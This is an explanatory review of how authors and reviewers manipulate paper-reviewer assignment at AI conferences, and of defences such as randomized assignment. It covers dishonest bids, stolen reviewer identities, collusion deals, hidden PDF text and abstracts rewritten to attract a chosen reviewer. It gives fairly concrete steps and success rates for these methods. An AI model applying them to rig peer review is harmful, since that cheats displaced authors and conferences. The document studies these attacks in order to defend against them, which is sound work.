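In *Making Paper Reviewing Robust to Bid Manipulation Attacks*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) found that a dishonest reviewer had a good chance of being assigned a chosen paper, even as a complete outsider. They built a synthetic conference from 2,446 real AI papers and 2,483 of their authors, generated bids from citations, and scored each pairing of paper and reviewer with the formula NeurIPS used in 2014. The dishonest reviewer bid "eager" on one paper and did not bid on any others. For reviewers ranked between 16th and 31st, the chance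 of getting the paper rose from zero to over 70%. For those ranked 2,048th or lower, it rose to 40%.

The 2014 formula weighted bids heavily, which helps explain the result. In the synthetic conference, 99% of its assignments went to reviewers who had bid positively on the paper, compared with 32% when Wu and colleagues used text similarity alone. The success rates therefore depend on the scoring formula and on how many honest reviewers bid, and would differ at a conference that relied less on bids.

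Wu and colleagues point out that the success of low-ranked reviewers is especially worrying because there are so many of them. An author may not know any of the ten leading experts on a topic well enough to ask for help, but if any reviewer can help, the author needs only one friend in the whole pool.

### Reviewers with stolen identities

An author with no willing friend can invent one. OpenReview is a non-profit platform that handles reviewing for most of the top AI conferences. Its staff investigated fraud at several conferences between February and April 2024 and again in April 2025, and found 94 profiles of reviewers and meta-reviewers with false identities. (A meta-reviewer weighs up the other reviews of a paper and recommends a decision.)

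Shah, Bok and colleagues (2025) describe the scheme in *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review*. Conferences need so many reviewers that they often recruit through open forms or self-created profiles. Dishonest researchers signed up with another researcher's name, employer and publications, but gave an e-mail address that they controlled themselves. They passed the organisers' check of publication records because the records belonged to qualified people.

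Journals had invited Hyung-In Moon's false reviewers because he suggested them, but at a conference a false reviewer joins a pool of thousands and software assigns the papers. To be assigned the paper they had written under their real name, an impostor could bid on it, or change the false profile or the paper's text to make the two look like a better match. If this worked, the impostor wrote a favourable review of their own paper. Some people created several false reviewers to improve their chances, and some also traded favourable reviews with other dishonest researchers.

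Checking e-mail addresses would not have stopped the impostors, because in all 94 cases someone had confirmed control of the address by clicking a link. Reputable universities hosted 92 of the addresses, and the other two used the domains of defunct institutions. Many universities let members and visitors create extra addresses, and in many of the cases the impostor had created one that resembled a colleague's name. An undetected impostor might receive invitations to review for years, because many conferences reuse the previous year's list of reviewers.

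The figure of 94 is a count of profiles, and one person could own several. Shah and colleagues describe the cases as attempts and don't say how many of the profiles were assigned to their owners' papers. There could also be false profiles that staff didn't detect.

### Deals between strangers

Xing and Brian found that by 2026 some reviewers were posting publicly on social platforms to find "bidding teammates" for a named conference, usually giving their subject area. Each person would bid on the other's paper and, if assigned it, give it a high score. Xing and Brian reproduce three of these threads, translated and paraphrased to protect the people involved, and say that such posts appear in every submission cycle.

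AAAI received similar reports about its 2027 conference. In an August 2026 letter, AAAI (2026) said it had evidence suggesting that people were trying to coordinate bids outside its system. It was particularly concerned about "2-cycles", in which two papers are each reviewed by an author of the other. It said it would block, in its main assignment runs, 2-cycles that resulted from mutual bids, and reminded authors that arranging such reviews could lead to rejection or a multi-year ban.

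A 2-cycle doesn't prove a deal, because two specialists in a small field may well want to read each other's papers. According to Cui and colleagues, the standard method would have created 950 such cycles from positive bids in the first round of AAAI 2026. The posts and AAAI's letter are good evidence that people seek these deals, but they don't show how many people make one.

It is puzzling that strangers collude through bids. Whoever sends their paper's number first gives the other person evidence of misconduct, and that person may be looking for people to report. Neither can see whether the other bid. The biggest problem comes after the software has assigned the papers. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a generous review is a benefit of 10 units to the author who receives it and a burden of 5 to its writer, with 4 for the effort of making it convincing and 1 for the risk of punishment.

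| | Partner writes a generous review | Partner writes an honest review |
|---|---|---|
| You write a generous review | 5 | −5 |
| You write an honest review | 10 | 0 |

The numbers are your payoffs. Whatever your partner does, you are 5 units better off if you write an honest review, because your review affects your partner's paper and not your own. The same is true for your partner. Raising the value of a generous review from 10 to 1,000 wouldn't change this, because what you write doesn't affect whether you receive one. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

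Xing and Brian then reason backwards. If both expect an honest review, neither has a reason to bid on the other's paper. If nobody will bid, neither has a reason to send a stranger their paper number, or to post an advertisement. So if the two deal only once and learn nothing afterwards, the arrangement should never begin.

### What keeps a deal alive

Xing and Brian argue that three things sustain these deals. Authors see the reviews of their own papers, so they can look for the generous review their partner promised. Major conferences have deadlines every two or three months, so partners can trade again. The online groups also persist, so members can warn each other about someone who took a favour without returning it.

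Partners who expect to trade again have something to lose by cheating. Let *g* be what a partner's help is worth on average at each deadline, and *w* the average cost of helping in return. Let *δ* be the weight a person gives to the next deadline, which is lower if the partnership may end before then. A person who keeps the deal going can expect (*g* − *w*) / (1 − *δ*) in total. A person who cheats gets *g* once and then nothing. Keeping the deal is at least as good when

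*δ* ≥ *w* / *g*

Suppose that a bid succeeds 30% of the time and that the reviewer loses 0.3 units by using it, because they give up a paper they would have preferred. With the figures from the table, *g* is 0.3 × 10 = 3 and *w* is 0.3 × 5 + 0.3 = 1.8, so the deal holds if *δ* is at least 0.6. If a language model cuts the effort of writing a convincing review from 4 units to 0.8, the threshold drops to 0.28, and partnerships with *δ* between 0.28 and 0.6 can now last.

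Xing and Brian tested this on 20,000 simulated reviewers who differed in how much they valued a good review and how much they valued the future. When a generous review took as much effort as in the first example, 68% could sustain a deal. With the lower effort, 92% could. The share reached 95% when a review took no effort, which could happen if authors wrote the reviews themselves and their partners submitted them. Nobody has measured how much effort these reviews take, so the direction of the change is more informative than the percentages.

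Xing and Brian's first explanation is weaker than they suggest. They assume that an author knows whether a partner who got the paper kept the promise. But reviewers at these conferences are usually anonymous. If none of the reviews is generous, a partner who cheated could claim never to have got the paper, and the author couldn't easily tell whether that was true unless the partner showed proof of the assignment. Xing and Brian recognise this problem for bids but not for reviews. Their model also leaves out people who keep a promise because they feel obliged to, which could make deals more stable than it predicts.

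### How much a pair gains

Xing and Brian simulated a conference with 6,000 papers, 9,000 reviewers and three reviews per paper. In the simulation, a pair who traded bids and generous reviews raised the chance of acceptance for each of their papers from 25.0% to 28.2%.

The gain is small because a bid often fails and one reviewer rarely decides whether a paper is accepted. A dishonest bid alone raised the chance of being assigned the partner's paper from 0.3% to 31%. If the pair's bids succeeded at that rate, each generous review that resulted raised the chance of acceptance by about ten percentage points. Reviewers who also manipulated the text match between their profile and the paper were assigned it 86% of the time. The gain rose with group size to a peak of 4.8 percentage points in groups of four. In larger groups, members competed for the three reviewer places on each paper.

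Xing and Brian also simulated a conference where 5% of reviewers colluded, using the most effective combination of methods. The colluders' papers displaced 70 papers by people who had not colluded, but the average quality of accepted papers fell by only 0.002 standard deviations. One generous review seldom gets a bad paper accepted, so the papers that swapped places were nearly all close to the borderline and about equally good. A conference that looked only at the average quality of its programme would therefore not notice the harm to the people whose papers were displaced.

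### CABAL's simulated reviewers

In *CABAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem with AI reviewers. They simulated a conference with 100 synthetic papers and 140 reviewers. A language model played the reviewers, using the profiles of real researchers, and graded each paper's quality in advance. They ran the conference once with honest reviewers and once with some reviewers colluding in rings of two or three, keeping the papers, profiles and assignment method the same. They repeated the comparison seven times.

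With honest bids, 28% to 30% of the papers that a ring wanted to help went to at least one of its members, because the members worked on similar topics. When the members coordinated their bids, the share rose to 72% to 77%. Ring members scored those papers about two points higher on a ten-point scale than honest reviewers did. With three reviews per paper, that raised a paper's average score by almost 0.9 points.

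The effect on the whole conference was again modest. The average review score rose from 4.34 to 4.47 when about a fifth of the reviewers with papers of their own were in rings, and to 4.72 when half were. When everyone was honest, the 30 papers with the highest review scores included 23 of the 30 with the best advance grades, and that number was still 22 or 23 on average when many reviewers colluded.

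Some of CABAL's results follow from how Zhou and colleagues set up the conference. Their formula adds twice the bid to the text similarity, so the strongest bid contributes 4 points and text similarity at most 1. Coordinated bids would probably work well under that rule. The colluding reviewers also had instructions to favour their partners' papers, so the two-point gap shows how a language model follows such an instruction. A human reviewer who has to defend a score to sceptical colleagues might be more cautious.

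CABAL and the study by Xing and Brian both found that bidding deals help particular papers much more than they change a conference's overall results. But both are simulations in which the researchers chose how many reviewers would collude and had them inflate their scores, so neither can show how common these deals are or what colluders gain from them at a real conference. To find out, researchers would need to know a conference's bids and assignments and which reviewers had made a deal.

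## Abstracts rewritten to reach a chosen reviewer, 2017 to 2025

Worries about dishonest bids led some venues to give up bidding. Hsieh and colleagues name CVPR, a large computer vision conference, and ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for major conferences on language processing. Text matching seemed much harder to cheat, because any reviewer can click "eager" on a friend's paper but few can produce a list of publications on its topic. According to Hsieh and colleagues, Wu and colleagues' defence against dishonest bids also relies on this idea, treating text similarity as the truth and checking bids against it.

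A colluding author and reviewer control much of the text the software compares. The author writes the abstract, and the reviewer can often choose which past papers count. Two studies, published in 2023 and 2025, tested how far this control goes.

### How software compares a paper with a reviewer

The older Toronto Paper Matching System compares topics. In *No more Reviewer #2* (2023), Eisenhofer, Quiring and colleagues explain the method using Autobid, an open-source version that the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy used in 2017 and 2018. The program extracts the text from the submitted PDF and cuts words to their stems, so that "attacker" and "attackable" both count as "attack". It drops common words such as "the" and counts how often each remaining stem occurs. A topic model, trained on a collection of papers to learn which words tend to appear together, then converts the counts into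 a mix of topics.

Suppose a paper is classified as 70% malware and 30% cryptography. The program multiplies each share by the reviewer's share of the same topic and adds the results. A reviewer whose past papers are 80% malware and 20% cryptography scores 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. A reviewer whose papers are 10% malware and 90% cryptography scores 0.34.

Newer systems use embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes from texts so that similar texts get similar lists. SPECTER, the model that Hsieh and colleagues studied because so many machine learning conferences used it, turns a paper's title and abstract into 768 numbers. According to *Paper-reviewer affinity modeling for OpenReview*, the platform's guide to its matching software, SPECTER's developers trained it on groups of three papers: one paper, a second that the first cites, and a third that the second cites but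 the first does not. The network learned to give the first two similar numbers and the third less similar ones. After training, it needs only a new paper's title and abstract, so adding a name to the reference list, which might influence a journal editor, has no effect on the score.

The software compares two embeddings, *a* and *b*, by their cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

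To get the top of the fraction, we multiply each number in one list by the number in the same position in the other, then add up the products. The bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. If we picture the lists as arrows, the similarity is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

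Embeddings have improved matching in some cases but not others. OpenReview's guide gives results on *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem*, which tests whether software can tell which of two papers a reviewer is better qualified to judge. When the difference in expertise was large, SPECTER was right 85% of the time and the Toronto system 80%. When it was small, SPECTER was right 57% of the time and the Toronto system 62%, where chance would give 50%. Because the software can barely separate two papers that a reviewer knows about equally well, a small change to one of them may be enough to reverse their order.

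### The best match or the average

A reviewer usually has several past papers, so the software has to combine their similarities to the submission into one score, a step known as pooling. Most conferences take either the maximum or the mean. Suppose a submission's similarity to Reviewer A's four past papers is 0.92, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.53, while all four of Reviewer B's papers score 0.80. Reviewer A ranks higher if the conference uses the maximum, but Reviewer B ranks higher if it uses the mean, because A's mean is only 0.65.

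| | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Reviewer B | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Reviewer A after removing the three weaker papers | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Reviewer A ranks higher under the maximum and Reviewer B under the mean. Either could be the right choice, because A may have moved into the field recently and written one paper on exactly this problem, while B has worked on related problems for years.

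The mean and the maximum are open to different kinds of manipulation. If A removes the three papers least similar to the submission from their profile, their mean rises from 0.65 to 0.92 and they overtake B, but their maximum stays the same. Rewriting the abstract affects the maximum more. If the author makes it slightly more similar to A's closest paper, raising that similarity from 0.92 to 0.96 without changing the others, the maximum rises by 0.04 and the mean by only 0.01.

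OpenReview's software takes the maximum by default. Hsieh and colleagues report that conferences generally prefer the maximum because it has given more accurate scores. The platform also lets reviewers exclude some of their papers before it calculates the scores. This option has a legitimate use, since a researcher who left a subject ten years ago may not want to review papers on it.

### Choosing reviewers at a security conference

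In 2017 and 2019, security researchers showed that authors could manipulate the fonts embedded in a PDF so that matching software read words that people couldn't see. Hsieh and colleagues point out that an author caught doing this would have no innocent explanation.

Eisenhofer and colleagues combined hidden text with visible edits and tested both against Autobid. They simulated the 2022 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, using its real committee of 165 reviewers and 32 of its accepted papers. They represented each reviewer by 20 past papers, and the software assigned each submission to the five reviewers with the highest scores for it. The simulated author had no accomplice and changed only the paper.

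The submitting author aimed to bring in a reviewer ranked sixth to tenth, remove one of the top five, or do both. Eisenhofer and colleagues chose reviewers already close to the paper's topic, because a cryptographer assigned to a paper on binary analysis would look suspicious. They first assumed that the author had full access to the assignment system and could hide any amount of text in the PDF. Under those conditions, 99.7% of attempts succeeded, in a median time of seven minutes.

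In papers that averaged 7,649 words, the program had to add or remove about 700 words to select a reviewer and about 1,030 to reject one. Rejection took more changes because top-ranked reviewers share many topics, so edits that push one down tend to push the others down too. Replacing all five reviewers took nearly 6,000 word changes and worked in only 65% of cases.

The results were much weaker without hidden text. Eisenhofer and colleagues limited the visible changes to what they thought a reader would accept, such as some extra references, a few synonyms and spelling mistakes, and a little new text from a language model. They also picked cases that needed no more than 1,000 word changes. Visible edits alone succeeded 41% of the time, or 67% with four times as many changes. This selection left out the harder cases, so an author restricted to visible edits would probably do worse overall.

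Authors don't normally have access to the assignment system, so Eisenhofer and colleagues also tested an author who knew only who was on the committee. This author collected the reviewers' public papers and trained substitute topic models on them. With hidden text, up to 90% of attempts to select a reviewer and 81% of attempts to reject one also worked on the real system. Success depended little on whether the author had found the same papers the conference used. But topic models vary between training runs, even on identical data, so the author had to find changes that worked on eight substitutes at once to be reasonably sure of success. This raised the typical number of word changes from about 2,000 to more than 7,500, roughly the length of the paper.

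Hidden text is also the easiest part to block. When Eisenhofer and colleagues replaced the PDF text extractor with software that reads the page as an image, as a person would, the hidden changes stopped working completely, but the visible edits worked as well as before. The new software took 56 seconds per paper, compared with 0.14 seconds for the extractor.

A lone author and a member of a collusion ring have different reasons to steer a paper's assignment. The lone author may want to avoid a known critic or, as Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest, to reach a reviewer who knows the topic less well and might overlook a flaw. Similarly, a patent applicant may do better with an examiner who doesn't specialise in the invention's field. But the author has to predict correctly which reviewers would be kind or careless. The study by Eisenhofer and colleagues tested only whether the paper reached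 the chosen reviewer.

### Two colluders at NeurIPS

Hsieh and colleagues studied a larger conference, NeurIPS 2023, and the newer kind of matching. They ranked 7,900 reviewers by SPECTER similarity to each of 3,218 accepted papers, then picked paper-reviewer pairs to treat as colluding. They mostly chose reviewers ranked 101st for the paper, because OpenReview sets the similarity to zero for anyone ranked below 100th, which makes an honest assignment very unlikely.

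The reviewer first removed every paper from their profile except the one most similar to the submission. The author then edited the abstract to resemble that paper. Hsieh and colleagues left the title unchanged because they suspected that other reviewers would be more likely to notice a strange title.

The edits work because SPECTER measures how similar texts are, regardless of what part a theme plays in the argument. Mentioning a topic only as background can make an abstract look much closer to papers on that topic. In one example, the submission described a way to connect language models with image models. The author added that such models had shown promise in helping robots find objects, which was the colluding reviewer's subject. This addition and a trimmed profile together moved the reviewer from 101st place to first.

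Shared words also raised the score, even when their meanings differed. In mathematics, a "manifold" is a kind of space, but an author can also write that the importance of privacy has increased "manifold". SPECTER's training may help explain this weakness, because the model learned to place papers close together if one cites the other, and papers often cite work they mention only in passing.

Hsieh and colleagues required the new abstract to be coherent, free of false statements and consistent with the paper. In the version that could run without supervision, a 2024 model from OpenAI, GPT-4, added one sentence of background and up to ten keywords. They tested 300 pairs in which the reviewer started in 101st place and 100 pairs for each of the other starting ranks:

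| Reviewer's original rank | Reached first place | Reached the top three | Reached the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20th | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| 101st | 74% | 89% | 93% |
| 501st | 60% | 76% | 83% |
| 1,001st | 48% | 63% | 67% |

The researchers also edited 25 abstracts with a person checking every change, as real colluders presumably would. The chosen reviewer again started in 101st place and reached the top five in 23 of 25 cases, the 92% given at the beginning of the first section. The stricter checks did not noticeably reduce the success rate, though 25 cases are too few to rule out a moderate drop.

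These edits are much shorter than the 700 words that Eisenhofer and colleagues needed, but their software compared whole papers. A sentence and ten keywords might come to 35 words in an abstract of 200, a larger share of the text than 700 words in a full paper. Each added word therefore counts for much more when software matches by title and abstract. Hidden text in the PDF is useless against this kind of matching, because the software takes the abstract from a box in the submission form.

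A reviewer ranked 1,001st out of 7,900 is closer to the paper than 87% of the pool, so the study did not test complete outsiders. Rewriting an abstract to reach such a reviewer still greatly widens the choice of accomplices. If an author had five friends scattered at random among the reviewers, the chance that at least one ranked 1,001st or better would be about even. Friends tend to work on related subjects, so the real chance is probably higher.

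### How much the profile matters

Trimming the reviewer's profile, without changing the submission, moved the reviewer from 101st place to the top five in 41% of cases and to first place in 15%. An accomplice could do this, and it would look as if the reviewer had just tidied up their profile.

This success must depend on the software's use of the mean, because trimming a profile cannot raise its maximum. The success rates in the table presumably do too, since the reviewers in those tests also trimmed their profiles. To compare the two pooling methods, Hsieh and colleagues ran a separate test in which the reviewers kept all their papers and only the author made changes. Reviewers who started in 101st place reached the top five in 49% of cases under the maximum and 32% under the mean.

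Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the maximum is more vulnerable than the mean. That is true if reviewers have to keep their papers, but the mean is probably more vulnerable if they can remove as many as they like. Trimming and rewriting together succeeded 93% of the time, apparently under the mean. Under the maximum, trimming should add little to the 49% from rewriting alone. At a conference that uses OpenReview's default, the maximum, about half is therefore a better guess than 93% for a reviewer who starts in 101st place. That is still a high success rate, because such a reviewer would almost never be assigned the paper honestly.

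A longer reviewer profile makes the mean similarity harder to manipulate, because the edited abstract has to resemble many papers at once. Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah report in *Vulnerability of Automated Text Matching–Based Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* that when reviewers had to keep ten papers in their profiles, only 19% of attempts reached the top five.

The colluders can plan their edits without knowing who else will be reviewing that year. Major conferences publish lists of past reviewers, and the SPECTER model is public, so the author can test edits on the previous year's pool. Hsieh and colleagues developed their edits on NeurIPS 2022 data, then checked the same pairs against the 2023 reviewers. The reviewer's rank after the edits was similar in both years, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.93 depending on the reviewer's starting rank. An author can therefore stop editing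 once the abstract works on last year's list, which avoids unnecessary changes that might look odd.

### Would an honest reviewer notice?

The paper will usually also go to honest reviewers, who might wonder why an abstract about data privacy contains so much vocabulary from another field. Hsieh and colleagues tested whether reviewers would notice, using 58 people who had or were studying for a PhD and had reviewed for machine learning or AI conferences in the past five years. Each read two papers, spending about ten minutes on each, and wrote a short review. They didn't know that the study was about manipulation.

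Of the 116 reviews, 67 were of papers with a manipulated abstract. The other 49 were of papers whose abstract GPT-4 had paraphrased without targeting any reviewer. Paraphrasing these abstracts made the comparison fairer, because participants might otherwise have reacted to the machine-written style instead of the manipulation.

No participant suspected malice, but they found the abstract inconsistent with the paper in 24.2% of the reviews of manipulated papers (about 16 reviews), compared with 6.3% of the other reviews (about 3). That difference is unlikely to be chance. They also called the manipulated abstracts incoherent more often (25.8% against 14.6%), but that difference could easily be chance.

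The result suggests that reviewers can't be relied on to catch colluders. Participants who noticed a problem took it for poor writing. Some complained that an abstract mentioned things that weren't in the paper, but they said this about a few of the harmless abstracts too. An accused author could blame carelessness, limited English or a language model.

Real colluders would probably attract fewer complaints than these abstracts did. No one had checked the edits, and the researchers had mistakenly tuned them to include more keywords than those in the main experiment. The rest of the paper was unchanged, whereas an author could add a few sentences to the introduction to match the new abstract. Reviewers were also asked directly about the abstract in the short reviews, which drew their attention to it. And an author could enter one abstract in the submission form and put a different one in the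 PDF, which reviewers mostly read, although a conference could check whether the two match.

The earlier, smaller study by Eisenhofer and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They gave each of 21 security researchers a paper to review briefly, then told them it might have been manipulated. Only one of the 12 with a manipulated paper thought this likely, and that person gave reasons unrelated to the edits. Two of the nine with an untouched paper were also suspicious. Asking reviewers to look out for manipulation might therefore produce more false accusations than discoveries.

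An honest reviewer who finds the abstract confusing may still give the paper a lower score. Hsieh and colleagues did not ask participants to score the papers, so the size of this reduction is unknown.

### From a high rank to a favourable review

A place in the top five doesn't guarantee that the reviewer gets the paper. The assignment software may give the reviewer another submission if that raises the total match score across all submissions. Hsieh and colleagues left out workloads and conflicts of interest. Eisenhofer and colleagues included workloads in one test and found that attempts succeeded slightly less often as the number of competing submissions rose from 200 to 1,000. An author can compensate by making the match stronger than necessary, or by resubmitting elsewhere if the first attempt fails.

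At a conference that allows bids, colluders can combine the two methods, which worked much better than bidding alone in Xing and Brian's simulation. Abolishing bids removes part of this advantage but gives text similarity more influence on the assignment.

The full method needs an accomplice, because only the reviewer can remove papers from their own profile. An author could still edit the abstract to attract a stranger. In the closest test, where reviewers kept all their papers, this worked in a third to a half of cases. But a stranger, unlike an accomplice, hasn't promised a good review, so the author would gain only by correctly guessing who would like the paper.

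Even that review is only one of the three to six that papers at these conferences typically get. Hsieh and colleagues considered only one colluding reviewer per paper. They did not estimate how much the author's chance of acceptance would rise, or look for real cases. They think such collusion may already be happening, but warn that a reviewer's high rank for a paper in past data is not evidence of it, because two people who work on the same problem will have a high similarity score without any manipulation.

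### What OpenReview changed

Hsieh and colleagues told OpenReview about the weakness before they submitted their study, which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. They report that the platform has since introduced safeguards based on their recommendations, and they add in their poster that leading conferences have used these safeguards. Their recommendations included longer reviewer profiles, a different way of pooling the scores and some randomness in the assignment, but they don't specify which of these OpenReview adopted.

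OpenReview has also moved from the original SPECTER to newer models. Its guide *How to Compute Affinity Scores Manually* strongly recommends combining SPECTER2 and SciNCL. On the test of reviewer expertise described earlier, this combination was right on 91% of the easy cases and 65% of the hard ones, better than SPECTER on both. But higher accuracy on unmanipulated papers doesn't make a model harder to manipulate. In preliminary experiments, Hsieh and colleagues found that SPECTER2 had similar weaknesses to SPECTER. They did not report a test of the combination.

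Reviewers can still exclude publications from their profile. *Computing Affinity Scores and Conflicts for large venues*, the platform's instructions for conferences with more than 2,000 submissions, explains how organisers can take these exclusions into account. It does not mention a minimum number of papers that a reviewer must keep. Organisers can also weight publications by type, for example by counting papers from established conferences more heavily than preprints.

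## Randomized assignment and other defences, 2020 to 2026

Dishonest bids and rewritten abstracts work well because conference software predictably picks the assignment with the highest total score. A colluder who raises one score far enough is certain to get the paper. In 2020 Jecmen and colleagues proposed randomized assignment, a lottery that caps the chance of any one reviewer getting any one paper. The lottery still favours good matches, so it loses much less expertise than giving every reviewer in the pool an equal chance would.

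### How the lottery works

The organisers first choose the cap, *q*. The software then maximises the same total as before:

Σ *x* × *s*

Here *s* is still the similarity score, but *x* is now the chance that a reviewer gets a paper, and it can't exceed *q*. The chances for each paper must add up to the number of reviewers it needs, and the chances for each reviewer can't add up to more than their maximum workload.

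In the earlier example with two papers and two reviewers, Reviewer 2 got a friend's paper by bidding "eager" on it. With a cap of one half, each reviewer has exactly a 50% chance of getting each paper, regardless of the bid. But the cap also lowers the average score of the assignment. On the honest scores, the better assignment totals 1.30 and the other 1.00, so the lottery averages 1.15, 12% below the best.

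The software then turns these chances into an actual assignment. Flipping a separate coin for each pairing could give a paper both reviewers or none, so the software instead finds a loop of undecided pairings, such as Reviewer 1, Paper A, Reviewer 2, Paper B and back to Reviewer 1. It alternately raises and lowers the chances around the loop by the same amount until at least one reaches 0 or 1. It chooses at random which chances to raise and which to lower, with odds that keep each pairing's chance the same on average, and repeats the process until every pairing is settled. In the example, one step is enough, and it amounts to a coin flip between the two possible assignments.

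Suppose that two colluders at a large conference bid on each other's papers, and that both bids would succeed without a lottery. A cap of one half gives each of them at most a 50% chance. If both chances are 50% and the draws are independent, both colluders get the other's paper 25% of the time, just one does 50% of the time, and neither does 25% of the time. But the cap doesn't make the draws independent, and Saveski and colleagues point out that different pairings can be correlated. With two 50% chances, the chance that both succeed could be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

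In the gain formula, the cap keeps *p′* at or below *q* for every evaluator, whether the author used a bid, a trimmed profile or a rewritten abstract. In the simulation by Jecmen and colleagues, the eighth-ranked reviewer always got the target paper by bidding dishonestly when there was no cap. With a cap of 50%, no dishonest bidder had more than a 50% chance of getting it.

The cap applies to each reviewer separately, so it is weaker against groups. An author with three false reviewer profiles, each with an independent 50% chance of being assigned the paper, would get at least one of them 87.5% of the time. Jecmen and colleagues also found a way to keep two reviewers from the same group, such as a university, off the same paper. With groups of 15, this did not reduce match quality any further. But the organisers have to know the groups, and stolen identities or strangers who met online would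 look unconnected.

### Which conferences have used it

OpenReview has offered randomized assignment since 2021. That year TPDP, a small workshop on data privacy, used it and capped the chance of any reviewer being assigned a given paper at 50%. AAAI used a cap of 52% when it assigned senior reviewers in 2022, and it randomized assignments again in 2023. AAAI 2025 used the standard method without randomization.

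The original lottery sometimes misses a chance to spread the risk without lowering the total score. *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* (Xu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two subjects. One has two papers and two equally good reviewers, and the other has three of each. Each paper needs one reviewer from its own subject. The smaller subject needs a cap of at least 50% on each reviewer's chance of getting a given paper. In the larger subject, the safest choice is to give each reviewer a one-in-three chance of getting each paper. But the original lottery treats this as no better than giving two reviewers a 50% chance each, because the total score is the same.

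Xu and colleagues replace *x* in the total with *x* − *βx*², so that each increase in a reviewer's chance of assignment adds less than the one before. NeurIPS set *β* to 0.1 in 2024 and 2025, according to *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026). With that value, two reviewers at 50% together add 0.95 to the total, while three at a third together add 0.967. The software therefore chooses the three, and a colluder's chance falls from 50% to 33% without lowering match quality.

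NeurIPS first assigned reviewers by lottery in 2024. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2024) report that the organisers wanted to stay close to the best possible match, and that they capped a reviewer's chance of getting any particular paper at 90%. On average, a paper's most likely reviewer had an 86% chance of getting it. This is weak protection against collusion, since two colluders could each still have a 90% chance of getting the assignment they want, and an 81% chance of both succeeding if the draws are independent. AAAI 2026 built on the same method, but the organisers' account does not give its cap.

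### What it costs

Xing and Brian put the cost of randomized assignment at 5% to 15% of match quality and attribute this to Jecmen and colleagues. Other figures are mostly lower:

| Data | Cap | Match quality kept |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2018, Jecmen and colleagues | 50% | 90.8% |
| ICLR 2018 with simulated bids, Cui and colleagues | 90% | 99.5% |
| NeurIPS 2024, Xu and colleagues | 90% | 98% |
| AAAI 2026, first round, Cui and colleagues | Not given | 97.2% |
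| Simulated conference, Xing and Brian | Not given | 96.8% |

The reported losses probably differ mostly because of the cap. The two ICLR results use the original method on the same papers, and the loss is 9.2% with a cap of 50% but 0.5% with a cap of 90%. The range of 5% to 15% is therefore reasonable for a lottery that substantially limits colluders, while the losses of 2% or less come from lotteries that barely limit them. The AAAI figure also includes the loss from other safeguards, such as choosing reviewers from different regions.

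These percentages measure similarity scores, and a reviewer with a slightly lower score may be just as competent. Saveski and colleagues used the lotteries at TPDP and AAAI 2022 to estimate the effect on reviewers' expertise. A lottery sends some papers to reviewers who would not otherwise have got them, which provides evidence about other ways of assigning papers. They weighted each review by the pairing's chance under the alternative rule, divided by its chance in the lottery. If a pairing had a 50% chance in the lottery and the standard method would always choose it, its review counted double. For pairings the lottery could never have produced, they had to estimate a range.

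They concluded that the lottery lowered reviewers' self-reported expertise only very slightly. At TPDP, reviewers drawn with a cap of 50% reported about as much expertise as reviewers chosen by the standard method would have. Both claims about how much the lottery worsens matches can therefore be right, because a tight cap may lower the similarity score by 9% but reduce real expertise much less. Nobody has shown how the lottery affects the accuracy of reviewers' judgments.

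### Can colluders still check on each other?

Xing and Brian argue that a lottery also undermines deals between strangers. Authors can't see bids, so when a partner doesn't get the paper, the author can't tell whether the partner was unlucky or never bid. A colluder could end the deal after a set number of failures in a row. That number must be low enough to deter a partner from secretly not bidding, but high enough that bad luck rarely ends a deal with a loyal partner.

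In their simulation, colluders who combined several methods of manipulation got the target paper 67% of the time without a lottery. A loyal partner would fail three times in a row only 3.5% of the time, so colluders could safely end the deal after three failures. With the lottery, the success rate fell to 31%. Colluders would have to wait for seven failures to keep the risk of dropping a loyal partner below 10%, but with any limit above five, a partner would do better to stop bidding, so no limit would meet both conditions.

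This result depends on a tight cap and on how much risk the colluders accept. If they accepted a 16% risk of dropping a loyal partner, a limit of five would work again. With NeurIPS 2024's looser cap of 90%, the success rate would probably fall only to about 61%, and a limit of three would still work. Friends who trust each other also don't need to check bids, and other partners could send a screenshot, although they could easily fake it or change the bid afterwards.

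Xing and Brian recommend that conferences publish their caps. Colluders who know that honest bids often fail will also know that they can't learn much from a failed bid.

### Authors who want to avoid a critic

The lottery limits each reviewer's chance of being assigned a paper but sets no minimum. This prevents a hostile reviewer from guaranteeing that they get a paper they want to reject. But an author can still reduce a critic's chance to zero by rewriting the abstract to look less like the critic's own work.

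Randomized assignment reduces what an author gains by steering a paper away from a critic. If the standard method would always assign the paper to that critic, steering can lower the critic's chance of reviewing it from 100% to zero. If the conference caps the chance of any reviewer getting a given paper at 50%, steering can lower it by at most half as much. But the cap also keeps the critic from reviewing the paper at least half the time, even when the paper deserves the criticism.

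Guaranteeing every reviewer a minimum chance of being assigned a given paper wouldn't help. AAAI 2026 gave each paper four reviewers from a pool of 24,854 in its first round, so an equal chance for everyone would be about 0.016%. A minimum high enough to be useful could cover only a few leading experts on each paper, and the software would have to identify them from the text the author had rewritten.

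### Rules about bids, mutual reviews and profiles

Organisers can also restrict particular methods of steering, with or without a lottery:

| Defence | What it limits | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| No bids | Dishonest bids | Ignores reviewers' preferences and makes text more influential |
| No mutual reviews | Two authors reviewing each other | Misses one-way favours and larger rings |
| Longer reviewer profiles | Trimmed profiles | Disadvantages new researchers and those who changed fields |
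| Mean or percentile instead of the maximum | Abstracts written to match one past paper | Overlooks experts with only one relevant paper |

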